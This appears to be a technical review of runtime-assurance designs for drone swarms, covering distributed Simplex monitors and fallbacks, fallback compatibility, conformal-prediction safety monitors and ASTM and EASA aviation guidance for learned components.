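A SOTER program can contain several monitored components, for example one for the battery and one for steering. Their guarantees combine if no two components control the same output, because each proof holds however everything outside the component behaves. This result doesn't extend directly to a swarm, because no fallback can guarantee separation from a neighbour that behaves arbitrarily and so could chase the drone and ram it.

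### Distributed Simplex: one monitor per drone

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give each drone its own monitor and fallback, and all the drones follow the same rules. Each drone needs only the positions and velocities of neighbours within its sensing radius. For each neighbour, the monitor calculates

h = √(4a(d − D)) − w.

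The square root is the highest closing speed from which both drones can still brake in time, so h is how far their actual closing speed is below that limit. The monitor calculates how fast h would fall under the worst possible accelerations of both drones, and multiplies this rate by the time between checks to get a threshold. If h is below the threshold, the fallback takes over. The policy regains control when h exceeds a multiple of the threshold for every neighbour.

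The fallback controller chooses the acceleration that raises the values of h fastest, giving more weight to neighbours with the smallest speed margins. It must also satisfy its half of the barrier condition for each pair, as in the half-share rule for distilled filters. Both drones in a pair calculate the same h, so if they check at the same moment and sense accurately, they both switch to the fallback, and neither depends on the other's unverified controller in a dangerous encounter.

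Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the team stays safe if it starts in a state from which every pair can brake. However, the threshold uses the rate at which h is falling at each check, and this rate can increase before the next check. In their flocking test, a was 5 m/s², D was 2 m and the monitors ran every 0.1 s. Suppose two drones are 2.64 m apart and closing at 2 m/s. Then h is 1.58 m/s and the threshold is 1.56, so the policies stay in control. If both drones accelerate towards each other until the next check, they will be 2.39 m apart and closing at 3 m/s. They need another 0.45 m to stop, so they end up 1.94 m apart, 6 cm too close. With the formula in the previous example and t = 0.1 s, the fallback would have taken over at 2.70 m.

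The proof also assumes that the fallback always has an allowed acceleration. With several neighbours and limited acceleration, there may be none, as can happen in Goarin and colleagues' controller when a drone hovers between two approaching drones.

In the flocking test, 15 simulated drones followed simple rules for staying together. Without the monitors, the drones repeatedly came closer than 2 m to each other before the flock settled at about 40 seconds. With the monitors, they never came closer than 2 m and settled after about 18 seconds, and each drone spent an average of 2.47 per cent of the time in fallback. The 4 m sensing radius was sufficient because, at the top speed of 2.5 m/s, the braking bound is 3.25 m and two drones can close another 0.5 m between checks, for a total of 3.75 m.

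In a second test, four drones safely followed crossing routes through a series of waypoints, even though each drone's unverified controller ignored the other drones. Each test was a single simulation, and neither used a neural network. The proof would also apply to a neural network, but one that often steers towards neighbouring drones would spend more time under the fallback controller.

### Why fallbacks have to be compatible

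The obvious fallback is to brake to a hover, which, like the braking bound, relies on both drones reacting. If only one drone in the timeline above brakes at 0.2 s, the gap falls below 0.3 m a third of a second later, before that drone has stopped.

Braking can also cause a collision. Suppose drones A and B fly at 1 m/s along perpendicular lines, with A 0.25 m from the crossing point and B 0.75 m from it.

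- If both continue, they pass 0.35 m apart.
- If both brake at 2 m/s², A stops on the crossing point and B stops 0.5 m short of it.
- If only A brakes, B hits it a quarter of a second after A has stopped.

A might brake alone because its monitor has detected a wall or a third drone. B then has to start braking within 0.2 seconds to stop 0.3 m short of A. With Δ = 0.1 s, B's monitor and fallback can take up to 0.2 seconds to respond, which leaves no margin.

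Each monitor therefore has to allow for its neighbours switching to their fallbacks at any moment. Mehmood and colleagues do this by considering every possible acceleration of both drones. Studt and Schildbach instead keep the drones' stopping regions apart, and Robust MADER has each drone avoid the others' announced trajectories, including the final stop. Fallbacks that swerve need a shared convention, such as the distillation study's rule of always swerving left.

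Desai and colleagues describe a similar problem inside a single robot, where one component's switch may require another to switch too. They leave such coordinated switching to future work.

### Newer versions of Simplex

A monitor can calculate the reachable states during flight, which is accurate but slow, or use a region computed in advance, which is fast but more conservative. Jäger and colleagues look for a compromise. Before flight, they analyse each fallback's ability to recover, and the monitor then combines this analysis with the current situation to work out where the fallback is safe. Their system can switch between several fallbacks. In three runs with one pair of fallbacks, it intervened three times, for at most 1.05 seconds, and kept the sideways deviation below the 1 m limit.

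*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception, letting a learned component and a safety component interpret sensor data together. This addresses the assumption in both SOTER and distributed Simplex that the monitor receives accurate positions.

*GURU* (2026), which uses Simplex at several levels of an engineering system, raises the problem of software faults shared by identical copies, which also applies to swarms. Experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that these faults are the main common-cause risk, and the established defence is to use different designs. If every drone in a swarm runs the same monitor, one error can disable all the fallbacks in the same situation. But different fallbacks are harder to make compatible, so it may be better to vary the code and sensors while keeping the avoidance rule the same.

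### What a monitor can check locally

A monitor with local information can check several things, and each check misses different failures.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted separation | Neighbours' positions and velocities, and a model of their motion | Manoeuvres the model leaves out |
| Barrier residual | The drone's own command, and neighbours' positions and velocities | Neighbours that break their half of the condition |
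| Unfamiliar inputs | The policy's inputs and its training data | Mistakes in familiar states |
| Conformal warning | Recorded failures | A set share of similar failures, and any new kind |

The simplest model for predicting separation assumes that neighbours hold their velocities. In the crossing example, until A begins to brake, this model predicts a safe gap of 0.35 m. A worst-case model allows for the braking but also raises alarms in many encounters that would have ended safely.

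The barrier residual from the distillation study is quick to compute, so a monitor can use it to stop an unsafe command before the drone executes it. For drones commanded by acceleration, the monitor can use h from distributed Simplex as the barrier, because h accounts for braking distance.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs checks whether the drone is still in the conditions its policy was trained for. Torens and Gupta (2025) describe an *operational design domain*, an explicit list of permitted conditions, such as altitude range, lighting, weather and a geofence, that software can check in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* reports a flight test of this approach. In the same project, a drone aborted its landing because of people on the ground, who were represented by puppets. For a swarm, the list should include the number and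 density of neighbours, since the distilled policies became less safe in larger teams. This kind of monitor can miss failures in familiar conditions and raise alarms in unfamiliar states that are harmless.

### Conformal warnings

*Conformal prediction* uses recorded examples to set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed miss rate of at most ε. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it to warn of states that a person would consider unsafe. The method measures the distance from each of N recorded error states to its nearest neighbour among the others. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these distances, where k is (1 − ε)(N + 1) rounded up. In flight, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current state is within this distance of a recorded error.

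With 50 recorded errors and ε = 10 per cent, k is 46. If a new error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 46, and so triggers an alarm, is at least 46/51, or about 90 per cent. The monitor therefore misses at most 10 per cent of errors.

This reasoning requires the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. Successive states in a flight are not independent, but the proof requires exchangeability only for error states from different flights. The assumption fails if the drones later fly in larger teams, at higher speeds or with a different policy. The alarms may also change which errors occur, because they make drones brake and their neighbours react.

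The guarantee covers missed alarms but not false ones, and lowering ε usually increases false alarms. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes earlier tests with a driver alert system and a robot gripper, in which less than 1 per cent of alerts were false positives. A swarm might need a much lower rate. If each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the monitor runs ten times a second, a drone brakes unnecessarily every 100 seconds on average. In a team of ten, this happens every ten seconds on average, and the crossing example shows that unnecessary braking can be harmful.

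A low miss rate also requires many recorded failures, at least 99 for 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent. The five-drone distilled policy collided in 0.7 per cent of episodes, so collecting 99 failures would take about 14,000 episodes. With exactly 99, the threshold is the largest of the recorded distances, so a single unusual failure could make the monitor raise alarms almost everywhere. A monitor that missed 10 per cent of failures would reduce this policy's collision rate from 0.7 to 0.07 per cent if the fallback always succeeded.

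The alarm also has to come early enough. If the recorded errors are the collisions themselves, a correct alarm may come at the moment of impact. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) deals with this by predicting the aircraft's state a short time ahead from its last three measurements and comparing the prediction with recorded failures. The researchers trained the monitor on ten sets of 50 unsafe simulated flights and tested it on 500 flights. Its miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit. Even a simple check against the known safety limit worked better on the predicted state than on the current one. For the two drones in the timeline, the monitor would have to predict a breach of the 0.3 m separation at least 0.45 seconds ahead. The drones close 0.9 m during the delay and braking, and without braking they would cover that distance in 0.45 seconds.

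Conformal methods can also bound errors in predicting where neighbours will go. Suppose a drone has recorded 99 such errors, each for a prediction 0.2 seconds ahead, and the 95th smallest is 8 cm. If the next error is exchangeable with these, it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being 8 cm or less, so the monitor can add 8 cm to the required separation. This guarantee applies to a single prediction. Over ten predictions, the chance that at least one error exceeds 8 cm could be as high as 50 per cent.

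*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) adjusts the margin during flight instead. Each drone regularly compares its neighbours' predicted and actual movements, then tightens or relaxes its barrier conditions accordingly. These updates control the average loss over a long period, but they do not guarantee a sufficient margin the first time a neighbour does something unexpected.

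### Drones that no monitor can detect

If a neighbour is outside both the sensing radius and the communication range, the monitor receives the same data as it would if the neighbour were not there. The monitor can flag when a known teammate's messages stop, but it cannot warn of an approaching drone that it has never detected.

The sensing radius therefore has to be at least as large as the switching threshold, which is 1.2 m for the drones in the timeline. If fog or a partly failed sensor reduces the range to 0.8 m, the monitor can restore the margin by slowing the drone down, provided it detects the loss. Two drones with a 0.8 m range can fly at no more than about 0.67 m/s each, because at that speed D + 2vt + v²/a is just under 0.8 m. Both drones have to obey this limit, so an undetected neighbour that doesn't slow down still breaks the guarantee.

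### What aviation guidance requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes a Simplex-like architecture for unmanned aircraft. It allows a "complex function", such as a neural network, that has not gone through the usual aviation software checks. But the input checks, monitor, switch and recovery function around it must meet the assurance level required by a safety assessment. ASTM lists the standard as active, and its non-mandatory appendices include examples with a machine-learning autopilot and neural-network flight control.

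The standard permits operation only in states where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Designers must also account for every delay from sensor input to completed recovery, which is where the SOTER simulations failed. They should specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

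The recovery function may use only data that has passed the input checks. In a swarm, that data would include the positions neighbours broadcast, so a drone might first have to compare them with its own sensor readings. ASTM wrote the practice with a single run-time assurance system in mind, but it also covers several systems if they do not control the same output. The drones in a swarm meet that condition, but meeting it does not ensure that their fallbacks are compatible.

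The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides its guidance on machine learning into four parts: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. It expects evidence about the training data and how well the model generalises, and asks how operators will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment (EASA, 2026). A monitor and fallback would therefore not replace evidence about how engineers trained the policy.

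These European requirements are not yet final. EASA describes Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, as a first set of objectives and not definitive guidance. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent. A swarm that flies by itself would probably count as advanced automation.

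The formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and the agency had not yet published its responses in September. The specifications cover AI that assists people or cooperates with them, and a second proposal will adapt them to individual areas of aviation. In November 2026, SAE and EUROCAE were still preparing a joint industry standard on developing learned components, according to *GURU*.
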